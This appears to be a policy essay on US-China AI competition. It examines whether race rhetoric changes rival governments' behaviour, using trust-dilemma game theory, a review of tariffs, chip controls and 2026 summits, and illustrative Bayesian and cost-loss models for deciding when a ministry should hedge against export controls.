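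Katzke and Futerman's argument begins with nuclear deterrence. China and Russia are protected partly because they could retaliate after an attack. If an American superintelligence could prevent that retaliation, both countries would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They might steal or sabotage the technology, or attack data centres and chip factories. An attack would risk war with the United States, but a government might think a limited attack less dangerous than permanent vulnerability. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk while racing only if its rival did not know what superintelligence could do, did not notice the project, or believed it could win the race itself. They think a project of that size could probably not stay secret.

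They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side will race, then:

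- holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*)
- racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which equals 3 − *p*

Racing and holding back are equally good for the government when *p* is one-third, and racing is better when *p* is higher. A call for a Manhattan Project that raised the government's estimate of *p* from 25 to 40 per cent would therefore change its best choice from holding back to racing, even if Congress never funded the project. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, as it could be in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would always be better and the call would not change the best choice.

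Katzke and Futerman think that in a trust dilemma, the two sides could agree to hold back and each check that the other was complying. They are fairly optimistic about checking, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. But American companies have since built data centres that run civilian AI and are part of the wider economy. The same data centre could answer customers' questions during the day and train a dangerous model at night, and a satellite photograph would not show the difference. The private build-out may therefore alarm a rival less than a state project would, but it is harder to verify that nobody is using it for a state project.

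How much this should worry Beijing depends on whether AI would give a sudden advantage or a gradual one. Katzke and Futerman accept that if military gains come gradually, other states can usually keep up, and the case for stopping a project by force largely disappears. A rival then has little reason to care whether Congress or Oracle's shareholders paid for the chips. If a sudden advantage is possible, the rival should care a great deal about who can decide how the chips are used. It would need to know this before the government takes control, while private and state data centres still look alike.

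## How have China and the United States reacted to each other's AI rhetoric?

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs that it justified partly by citing a Chinese planning document, and in 2025 China seems to have turned against an American chip partly because of a television interview. These are the closest either state has come to a costly response to the other's rhetoric. In both cases, the government could also cite actions the other side had already taken.

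### "Made in China 2025"

In May 2015, China's State Council issued "Made in China 2025", a plan to move Chinese manufacturing into more advanced products in ten sectors, including chips, robots, aircraft and electric cars. One target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025.

In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation into Chinese technology practices. Its March 2018 report treated the plan as evidence of what Beijing wanted, and officials then aimed the first tariffs at products from the plan's sectors. Those tariffs, of 25 per cent on about $34 billion of Chinese goods, began on 6 July 2018.

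These tariffs came more than three years after the plan. The plan's text had not changed in that time, but the United States had a new president. The investigation also accused China of many actions, such as pressing foreign firms to hand over technology and using state money to buy foreign companies. American officials used the plan to present those actions as a single strategy and to choose what to tax. This supports Goddard's view that stated reasons help governments interpret actions. It is weaker evidence that a government will respond to words before the other side has acted.

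Beijing then stopped using the name "Made in China 2025". In June 2018, after Washington had published its tariff list but before it collected any of the tariffs, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were playing down the plan and that state media had largely stopped mentioning it. Premier Li Keqiang had included the plan in his three previous annual reports to the legislature, but he left it out in March 2019. The spending continued, however, and in October 2019 the government set up its second national chip fund, worth about 204 billion yuan ($29 billion), almost 50% larger than the first.

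Chinese officials stopped using the plan's name because Washington was reading what they said, even as the funding grew. An American analyst who judged Chinese industrial policy by how often officials mentioned the plan would have wrongly concluded that Beijing was giving it up. Any government that knows a rival is using its rhetoric as an indicator can likewise change what it says without changing its policy.

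### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set targets for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan may have been partly a reaction to the Obama administration's October 2016 reports on the future of AI, since China specialists noticed similarities between the plan and the reports.

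Some Americans treated these targets as forecasts. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. According to *Transformer*, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen presented the contest as at least as important as the space race.

The plan also aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030, a target that some American accounts mistakenly presented as planned government spending. In 2019 CSET estimated that the Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, far less than the tens of billions others had suggested. CSET had little reason to understate China's spending, since people who worked there later helped design the chip controls. Private investment was modest too. Transformer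 reports that Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The plan therefore reflected China's ambitions fairly well but was a poor guide to its budget. It also changed how Americans talked about China much sooner than it changed American policy. Congress created the NSCAI, which cost very little, about a year after the plan, but the first sweeping chip controls came more than five years after it. By then American officials could also cite China's military modernisation and its surveillance of Uyghurs as reasons for them.

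### What each side did after the other spoke

The table separates the words in each episode from the costly acts that the responding government could already see.

| Words | Costly acts already visible | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Made in China 2025", May 2015 | State chip fund; alleged pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology | American tariffs, July 2018 |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Modest state spending on AI | Congress creates the NSCAI, August 2018 |
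| American criticism of "Made in China 2025", early 2018 | Tariff list published; ban on American sales to the telecoms firm ZTE | Beijing drops the name, from June 2018 |
| Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark, July 2025 | H20 sales blocked in April and allowed again in July | Chinese regulators turn against the H20, from late July 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nearly three years of sweeping chip controls | China proposes an international AI organisation, July 2025 |
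| American leaders on staying ahead of China, September 2026 | Nearly four years of sweeping chip controls | Foreign ministry criticism the next day |

Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology is the best evidence that rhetoric can prompt a costly response. He made it on 15 July 2025, just after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again. Sixteen days later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The *Financial Times* reported in August that senior Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting and that regulators had then looked for ways to discourage purchases. Companies that complied gave up useful computing power.

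But the report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. It already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and American lawmakers had proposed putting tracking technology in exported American chips. Lutnick was also explaining his government's recent decision to allow H20 sales. The decision could have looked like a concession, but he told Beijing it was meant to create dependence. An analyst who watched only for threats to withhold chips would have missed the remark's importance, because Lutnick was talking about selling them.

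### Chinese commentary on American rhetoric

The Action Plan came out the same month. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad military benefits. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line on global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

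If that is right, American rhetoric can weaken the people in China who most want restraint, even when it has no effect on spending. But this is one person's secondhand remark, and it is hard to find a safety rule that China dropped as a result. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, and his officials must have prepared the proposal before they saw the Action Plan. That October, China's legislature amended its cybersecurity law to include a provision on monitoring AI risks.

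Commentary in 2026 mostly treated race talk as a sign of American anxiety. On 13 September Trump said that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against losing the American edge. Dario Amodei had just called for slower AI development, but only as far as American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Chen (2026) gathered Chinese reactions in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University, said that containing China was pushing safety aside in American policy. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States would not hold back China's progress. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

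Nobody in the *Global Times* article called for a new fund, a stockpile or a state AGI programme in response. That is some evidence that Beijing responds to American rhetoric with rhetoric rather than new policy, though the newspaper would be unlikely to reveal secret precautions. Its English edition is written for foreigners, and its editors have reason to make China look calm.

In July, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further even though it had just offered talks on AI, according to Asia Times (2026). The remote access rule proved them right within four months. But a forecast that controls tighten every year would have been just as accurate.

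### Retaliation and preparation

China's most costly public responses have followed American actions.

| American action | Chinese response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 | 66 days |
| Wider chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |
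| Controls extended to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | New controls on rare earth exports, 9 October 2025 | 10 days |

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect, with each round encouraging the next. This is plausible for these cases, in which the two governments were responding to each other's policies, and China has never cut off mineral supplies in response to a speech about winning the race.

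These cases show only when Beijing retaliates, however, and retaliation nearly always follows an act. The argument that Beijing reacts to talk is about preparation, which can begin much earlier and go unreported. Officials could hardly have chosen the minerals for the December 2024 ban, drafted it and got it approved in a single day, so they had probably prepared it while the American controls were still rumours. Beijing may therefore prepare when it hears a specific warning but wait for the act before it responds in public.

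Chip funding is a better measure of preparation. China set up its first national chip fund in September 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, years before American talk of an AI race. It set up the second in October 2019, after the United States restricted sales to ZTE and Huawei. It announced the third, worth 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), in May 2024. Palladium lists this fund among China's responses to the chip controls, along with new tax incentives and limits on exports of gallium and germanium.

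The funds came about five years apart, which looks more like a regular funding cycle than a series of reactions. Their growth is more suggestive of a reaction, since the second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. American controls probably explain some of that increase. Race rhetoric may explain some too, but it was common throughout the years when the controls were tightening, so we cannot separate the two effects using the funds alone.

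### General AI in Chinese plans

China's plans show little sign of increasingly treating AGI as a prize to win, as they should if American speeches about a race to AGI had persuaded Chinese leaders. The government announced its AI+ initiative in March 2024, more than a year before the Action Plan, and issued the detailed version in August 2025. According to Transformer, the initiative aims to spread AI through industry, its most urgent concerns are the economy and an ageing population, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

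In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government pledges to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. The Chinese term is also less dramatic than "AGI" is in English, and closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that many countries could use at once.

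Chinese officials' interest in general AI also seems to have followed a product rather than a speech. The Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Official wording was no more urgent three years later, even though American politicians and companies had kept talking about an AI race.

China's public plans are also rhetoric, and they are limited evidence of its intentions because Beijing could have learned from the fate of "Made in China 2025" to leave alarming language out of them. A large state effort to build AGI would be harder to hide, because it would need a concentration of computing power that China does not appear to have attempted.

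It is less clear whether China has chosen not to race or is unable to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' different approach to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chip shortage is the main reason, American export controls have helped cause this restraint, and it might not last once China can make enough chips of its own.

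### Does reacting to talk create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He fears that people who act on the story could make it true. Rendall and colleagues quote him and share the concern. They add that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

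Grace Werner explains in Palladium that American companies aim their AI rhetoric mainly at officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If those leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to spend whatever it took to catch up, or to stop American development by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Either response would seem to confirm the American rhetoric.

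A serious objection to reacting early is that a precaution can look like an attempt to race. Suppose Beijing responds to hostile American speeches by stockpiling chips in case a ban follows. American officials cannot easily tell a stockpile meant to keep Chinese companies running from one meant for a state AGI project. They might cite the stockpile as a reason for a ban that otherwise might not have had enough support.

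So far the objection rests mostly on an argument about incentives. Rendall and colleagues cite Werner for the claim that China may feel compelled to race, but she does not identify a Chinese decision that followed from American speeches alone. The measures she lists came after the chip controls. "Made in China 2025" is a better example of a self-reinforcing cycle, because the American reaction to that text led to tariffs, which strengthened the case in Beijing for self-reliance. Even there, the tariffs probably had a much larger effect than the speeches.

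Chinese policy appears to have followed China's own priorities. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals within five years, and that AI+ fits this approach. After nine years of American race rhetoric, China is not visibly racing to AGI.

This reply is much weaker as reassurance about the future than as an account of the past. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. That would explain why the speeches have had so little effect, but evidence could change policymakers' minds quickly. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself says it is plausible that AI will eventually reach a stage where the leader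 can keep its advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders concluded that this stage was close, they might start to believe speeches they had ignored for years.

### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi Jinping's three meetings in 2026 are a chance to see whether either side takes friendly words as seriously as hostile ones. The two governments had little earlier dialogue on AI to build on. Their officials discussed it in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

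At the first summit, in Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain. Their caution proved justified twelve days after the ministry's statement, when the US government told exporters that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covered Chinese companies outside China.

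On 21 July, news came out that the United States and China were reportedly planning to hold talks in September, which would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the offer to American fear of losing the race, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

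On 20 September Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the proposal. An analysis from Fudan University had reasonably predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls, because trade negotiators were handling AI.

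Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Yet the official Chinese account still used "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). A reader of the American account might have thought that Beijing had adopted Washington's view of where AI was heading, which the Chinese account did not support.

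The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent, before the third meeting, had described the two countries as competitors that should still share methods for testing AI. Five days later, the US government filed the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The meeting was warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and notes that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. But when Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to *Trump Rejects Global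 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise is hard for either side to check. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

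Conciliatory statements on trade came with more concrete commitments than those on AI. The 2026 meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, Ng reports. Exporters can see whether a tariff has fallen, and a government that breaks the truce can expect retaliation. Beijing therefore had better reason to believe American promises on trade than friendly American statements about AI.

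There is no public sign that either side changed its AI policy because of the other's friendly words. Washington tightened its chip controls soon after the first summit and just before the third, and China kept working towards chip self-reliance. Hostile words from American leaders in September also had no visible effect on Chinese spending. This suggests that Beijing discounts both friendly and hostile rhetoric, and it has been right to discount friendly rhetoric when it comes to chips.

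Bessent offered reassurance after Shenzhen, saying on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) took this to mean that he saw no need for more. Three days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its restricted list. That could count as enforcing existing limits, so Bessent had not necessarily misled anyone, but the distinction would have done little to reassure a Chinese company that rented its chips from Megaspeed.

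## How far should a speech change a rival's estimate, and when does acting early pay?

A Chinese ministry deciding whether to buy chips early has to estimate both the probability of a new American control after a given speech and the probability above which buying early is worthwhile. People who disagree about whether to act on rhetoric seldom give figures for either. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so every probability and cost in the calculations below is illustrative.

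### From a speech to a probability

Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of major new chip controls within a year, and then hears one of three kinds of American statement. How far it should change its estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if controls are coming than if they are not.

| What the ministry hears | Chance of hearing it if controls are coming | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after hearing it | Estimate if it never comes |
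|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General race talk | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 22% | 8% |
| A campaign for controls by an influential group | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 37% | 10% |
| A specific statement by the responsible official | 40% | 4% | 10 | 71% | 14% |

In 1,000 such years, 200 would bring new controls and 800 would not. The official would make a specific statement in 80 of the 200 and in 32 of the 800. Controls would therefore come in 80 of the 112 years with a specific statement, or 71 per cent. General race talk would occur in 190 of the years with controls and 680 of those without, so hearing it would raise the chance of controls only from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent (190 in 870).

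The official's statement is the best indicator of the three, even though it has the lowest hit rate, because officials rarely say such things when they have nothing planned.

Warning intelligence, which tries to tell governments when a rival is preparing a hostile act, relies on the same reasoning. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in this work for the American government from 1949 to 1980, tells analysts to ask how rare a sign is and how likely it would be if the rival were not preparing for war. She considered North Korea's propaganda against the United States meaningless as a sign of an imminent attack because it had been so intense for so many years. American race talk since 2017 has a similar weakness.

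In the example, a year without race talk would lower the estimate by 12 percentage points, while a year with it would raise the estimate by only 2. But Grabo notes that officials sometimes comment less on an issue because it has become so important that everyone is waiting for guidance from the top.

She also gives an example in which overheard talk was accurate. In 1965 and 1966, North Vietnam urged its own people to enlist and work longer hours while telling foreigners that it had no troops in South Vietnam. Some American analysts dismissed the domestic campaign as propaganda, but it was the better guide to what Hanoi was doing. This supports giving more weight to what politicians tell their own side. However, Hanoi controlled its press, while anyone with money can run a campaign in Washington, so the example may apply less well there.

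The starting estimate depends on what the ministry is trying to predict. When the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that further updates would come at least once a year. So the ministry might start at 90 per cent if it is predicting any further tightening, and even the official's statement would raise that only to 99 per cent. A starting estimate of 20 per cent suits a narrower event, such as a ban on the particular chip its companies depend on.

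### What the ministry already knows

The likelihood ratio has to be conditional on everything the ministry already knows. When Jake Sullivan gave his speech in September 2022, the US government had already stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips. An official then has reason to defend that restriction whether or not he is planning another. The chance of such a speech might be 80 per cent if more controls are coming and 40 per cent if they are not, which would make the ratio 2 instead of 10. If earlier leaks had raised the ministry's estimate to 70 per cent, the speech would raise it to 82 per cent.

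Even the official in charge would have told listeners very little by endorsing the remote access rule on 12 November 2026, when The Information was already calling it "long-awaited".

Several speeches from one campaign should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Once a coalition has decided to campaign, its later speeches are almost certain to follow regardless of what the government is planning, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. If three members call for controls, the ministry should apply the campaign's ratio of 2.3 once, which raises its estimate from 20 to about 37 per cent. Applying it to each speech separately would raise the estimate to 76 per cent. A speech from someone who usually opposes controls deserves a separate update, because the coalition's decision does not explain it.

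Press reports are often not independent evidence either. Grabo writes that newspapers mostly mirror what the government already knows, since officials brief reporters and leak to them. Ten articles that rely on one official count as roughly one piece of evidence.

American analysts experimented with formal updating of this kind. They listed the possible outcomes, set a time limit and agreed on starting odds, then judged how likely each new report would be under each outcome. Grabo describes a study that applied the method retrospectively to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For mid-September, it put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against there being Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans found the missiles. Three weeks of evidence therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 3, which is no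 more than a moderately informative speech might have.

She thought the method was useful mainly because it made analysts examine the evidence and reveal where they disagreed. She also warned that statistical treatment can make poor data seem more accurate than they are, and that analysts who dislike the answer will adjust their inputs until they are comfortable with it. Both warnings apply to an estimate of 71 per cent built on invented ratios.

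### When a hedge pays

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule, the cost-loss model, to turn a probability into a decision. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to 1922 and gives the example of ice on a road, where someone can pay for protection or risk a larger loss. According to Palmer and Richardson in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents should take it whenever the probability exceeds 10 per cent.

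A hedge against chip controls usually prevents only part of the loss. Suppose that stockpiling costs *C* and saves *S* if the controls come, and that *p* is the probability that they will. The expected saving is *pS*, so the ministry should stockpile when

*p* > *C* ÷ *S*

With a cost of 10 and a saving of 40, the stockpile is worthwhile only if the ministry's estimate is above 25 per cent. After general race talk the estimate is 22 per cent, and the expected saving of 8.7 is less than the cost. The estimate was also below the threshold before the talk, so the talk does not change the ministry's decision. The campaign raises the expected saving to 14.7 and the official's statement raises it to 28.6, so either would justify the stockpile.

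If a ministry follows this rule at a probability of 37 per cent, nearly two out of three of its stockpiles will turn out to be unnecessary. Over 100 such decisions, though, stockpiling costs 1,000 and saves about 1,470. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of how to combine probabilities from different sources, points out that even a forecaster who knew the true probability would take some precautions that proved unnecessary. An auditor who treats every unused stockpile as a mistake would push the ministry towards waiting too long.

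In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. Her examples are Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. In the chip example, a ministry that waited for the published rule would treat 71 per cent the same as 22 per cent.

### When the hedge makes the policy more likely

The calculation so far assumes Washington does not react to the hedge. But American officials may cite a stockpile as proof that China is racing, much as they used "Made in China 2025" to justify tariffs. Suppose stockpiling raises the probability of controls by *d*, and controls cost an unprepared China *L*.

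Without the stockpile, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the ministry pays *C* and then faces a smaller loss, *L* − *S*, with the higher probability *p* + *d*. Stockpiling reduces the total only when

*pS* − *d*(*L* − *S*) > *C*

If the unhedged loss is 100 and *d* is 0.1, the feedback reduces the hedge's expected saving by 6. After the campaign, the saving falls from 14.7 to 8.7, which is less than the hedge's cost of 10. After the official's statement, it falls from 28.6 to 22.6, so the hedge is still worth buying. The feedback raises the threshold for buying the hedge from 25 to 40 per cent.

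The result at 37 per cent depends heavily on the size of the feedback. Stockpiling is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of controls by less than about 8 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the effect that precisely. At 71 per cent the uncertainty matters much less. Even if stockpiling made controls certain, the expected loss would be 70, slightly less than the 71 expected if the ministry did nothing.

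The feedback is likely to be larger when the hedge is easy to see and supporters of a control still need votes, and smaller when officials have already decided. A hedge could also make controls less likely if it gave Beijing something to bargain with; with *d* at minus 0.1, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. In late 2025, for example, Washington suspended its controls on subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies for a year in exchange for a suspension of Chinese controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. But Beijing had imposed those controls in response to an American rule. If it had imposed them after a speech, it might have made the rule more likely.

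Too much fear of provoking a rival can also do harm. Grabo describes one theory of why Stalin ignored the warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. On this theory, he expected an attack but hoped to delay it by appeasing Hitler, so he refused to admit the danger in public. Whatever his reasons, Germany attacked, and his policy had left Soviet forces less ready.

### How much time a warning gives

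A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to notice it, make a decision and carry out the hedge. A company that needs four months to order and receive chips gets no benefit from a speech three weeks before a ban, however clear the speech is.

Exemptions and delays can extend the time available to act. Rhodium Group recorded that Nvidia's temporary permissions in 2022 lasted six months for supporting American customers and a year for its Hong Kong facility. The November 2026 rule allowed 90 days for existing data centres and 30 days for some shipments already in transit to arrive.

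Secrecy shortens the time to act, as does a rush of other buyers ordering the same machines. Buyers can also have more warning of some parts of a rule than of others. According to Morrison Foerster, the industry had generally expected some parts of the November rule, but not others that would have major effects.

Waiting makes sense if it brings better information while the hedge still works. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst deciding whether to raise the alarm now or wait to learn more. The choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent and how much time a response needs.

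Suppose the ministry has heard the campaign and fears the feedback from stockpiling, so its estimate is 37 per cent and its threshold for acting is 40 per cent. It could wait six weeks to see whether the responsible official says anything specific. If such a statement still has a likelihood ratio of 10, there is a 17 per cent chance that the official makes one, which would raise the estimate to 85 per cent. The stockpile would then be worth about 18 after all costs. If the official says nothing specific, the estimate falls to 27 per cent and the ministry does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 3 on average, while stockpiling immediately would lose about 1.

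But if prices rise and deliveries slow in those six weeks, the stockpile might save 20 instead of 40 for the same cost. It would then not be worth buying, even at an estimate of 85 per cent.

Chip factories need a different calculation because they take years to build. If there is a 20 per cent chance of major controls each year, independently of other years, the chance that they come within ten years is 89 per cent. A factory programme that costs 60 and saves 80 if controls come is worth starting when that chance exceeds 75 per cent, so Beijing should start it before hearing any speech. The official's statement would raise the ten-year chance only from 89 to 96 per cent, and general race talk would hardly change it.

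The longer a preparation takes, the more the decision to start it depends on the general state of relations rather than on any one speech. This weakens the claim that a rival must listen to speeches because chip industries take so long to build. Beijing, for example, had begun its chip programme by 2014. Speeches are more useful for deciding on hedges that take a few months, such as stockpiling.

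### Which responses to try first

The table ranks some possible Chinese responses, starting with those that need the least evidence. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Response | Cost | Can Beijing reverse it? | How provocative it looks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which companies and systems depend on American chips | Very low | Nothing to reverse | Hardly at all | Weeks |
| Adapt software to run on Chinese chips too | Low to moderate | Easily | Little | Months |
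| Stockpile chips and spare parts | Moderate | Partly, since companies can use them, but chips go out of date | Somewhat, because trade figures reveal it | Months |
| Fund new chip factories | Very high | Hardly | Very, if officials announce targets | Years |
| Restrict mineral exports | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Yes, though buyers may have found other suppliers | Extremely | Days, if officials have prepared |

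A response near the top of the list can make sense even at the starting estimate of 20 per cent. If surveying the country's dependence on American chips costs 1 and saves 10, it is worth doing at any estimate above 10 per cent. Stockpiling needs evidence closer to the official's statement if the feedback is as large as in the example. Factories are low on the list because a mistake would be so expensive, although the ten-year calculation may still favour them.

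Grabo found that officials were most receptive to early and tenuous warnings when they could take a preliminary step with little risk or expense, such as a diplomatic approach. They were much less receptive when acting meant calling up reservists or moving troops, particularly if the adversary might react. Their reluctance was partly natural caution, but it was also reasonable. A weak warning is enough to justify an inexpensive step that the rival will not notice.

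### What false alarms do to the listener

False alarms can lead people to ignore a later warning that is correct, as well as to build needless stockpiles. In 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and began forecasting a major offensive in the first week of October. Grabo recalls in *Strategic Warning* that they dropped the forecast after eight weeks. They still believed it, but their readers had begun to question it. The offensive came in mid-February.

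For at least a year before the Korean War, analysts received about one report a month claiming that North Korea would attack on a particular date. When one named June 1950, they believed it no more than the others. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted some or all of these reports. A government planning chip controls could leak drafts it did not intend to use, until its rival stopped reacting.

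False alarms of this kind often predict the right event but the wrong date. Grabo cites a study of 162 attacks for which the attacker had set a date. About 44 per cent started late and about 5 per cent started early. She concludes that analysts can judge whether an attack is coming much better than they can judge when. Governments also miss their own deadlines for economic measures, as Biden did with the order on investment in China. If a predicted control fails to appear on time, the ministry should therefore lower its estimate somewhat, but not to zero. It should also prefer hedges that will still be useful if the control comes a year late.

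Failing to foresee an attack can lead to overreaction. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 surprised some American officials, who then spent a long time worrying about an invasion of Romania, although there was almost no sign of a military build-up against it. Chinese analysts who failed to foresee the November 2026 rule might read too much into the next American speech.

Grabo thought that analysts usually erred towards saying too little. Predicting an event that never happens looks worse for an analyst than failing to predict a real one, because the failure can always be blamed on a lack of evidence. Most professional warning analysts, she writes, would rather raise several false alarms than miss an attack. That makes sense for a military alert, which is a small burden compared with the kind of disaster she had in mind, such as China's entry into the Korean War. The argument is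 weaker for a hedge that costs a quarter of what it saves and may provoke the other side. The ministry could instead give its leaders a probability and an estimate of costs each time, so that one unused stockpile would not discredit the next warning.

### Scoring the AI cases

Labeling a warning simply right or wrong is often misleading. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. The statements in the table need such a spectrum, because several predicted one part of a policy and missed another.

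| Statement | Speaker's power over the policy | Specificity | Lead time | Did policy follow in the stated direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House task force calls for an AI Manhattan Project, September 2020 | Advisory | Low, since its proposals were about buying weapons | None | No |
| NSCAI recommends equipment controls, March 2021 | Advisory | High for equipment | 19 months | Partly; AI chip controls went much further than it advised |
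| Alan Estevez announces a policy review, July 2022 | Head of the responsible agency | Low | 10 to 14 weeks | Controls tightened, but he had given no direction |
| Jake Sullivan calls for the largest possible lead, September 2022 | National security adviser | Medium | 3 weeks | Yes for equipment; Nvidia's letter came before the speech |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a state project, June 2024 | None | Medium, with a date of 2027 or 2028 | Still open | Not yet |
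| USCC calls for an AGI programme, November 2024 | Advisory | Medium, with legal powers but no sum | None | Not within two years |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House | Low on direction | 2 to 16 months | Policy moved both ways |
| Trump says China may buy the H200, December 2025 | President | High | 5 weeks | Yes, looser |
| Dario Amodei compares chip sales to arming North Korea, January 2026 | None | Medium | 10 months | Partly; remote access tightened but H200 sales continued |
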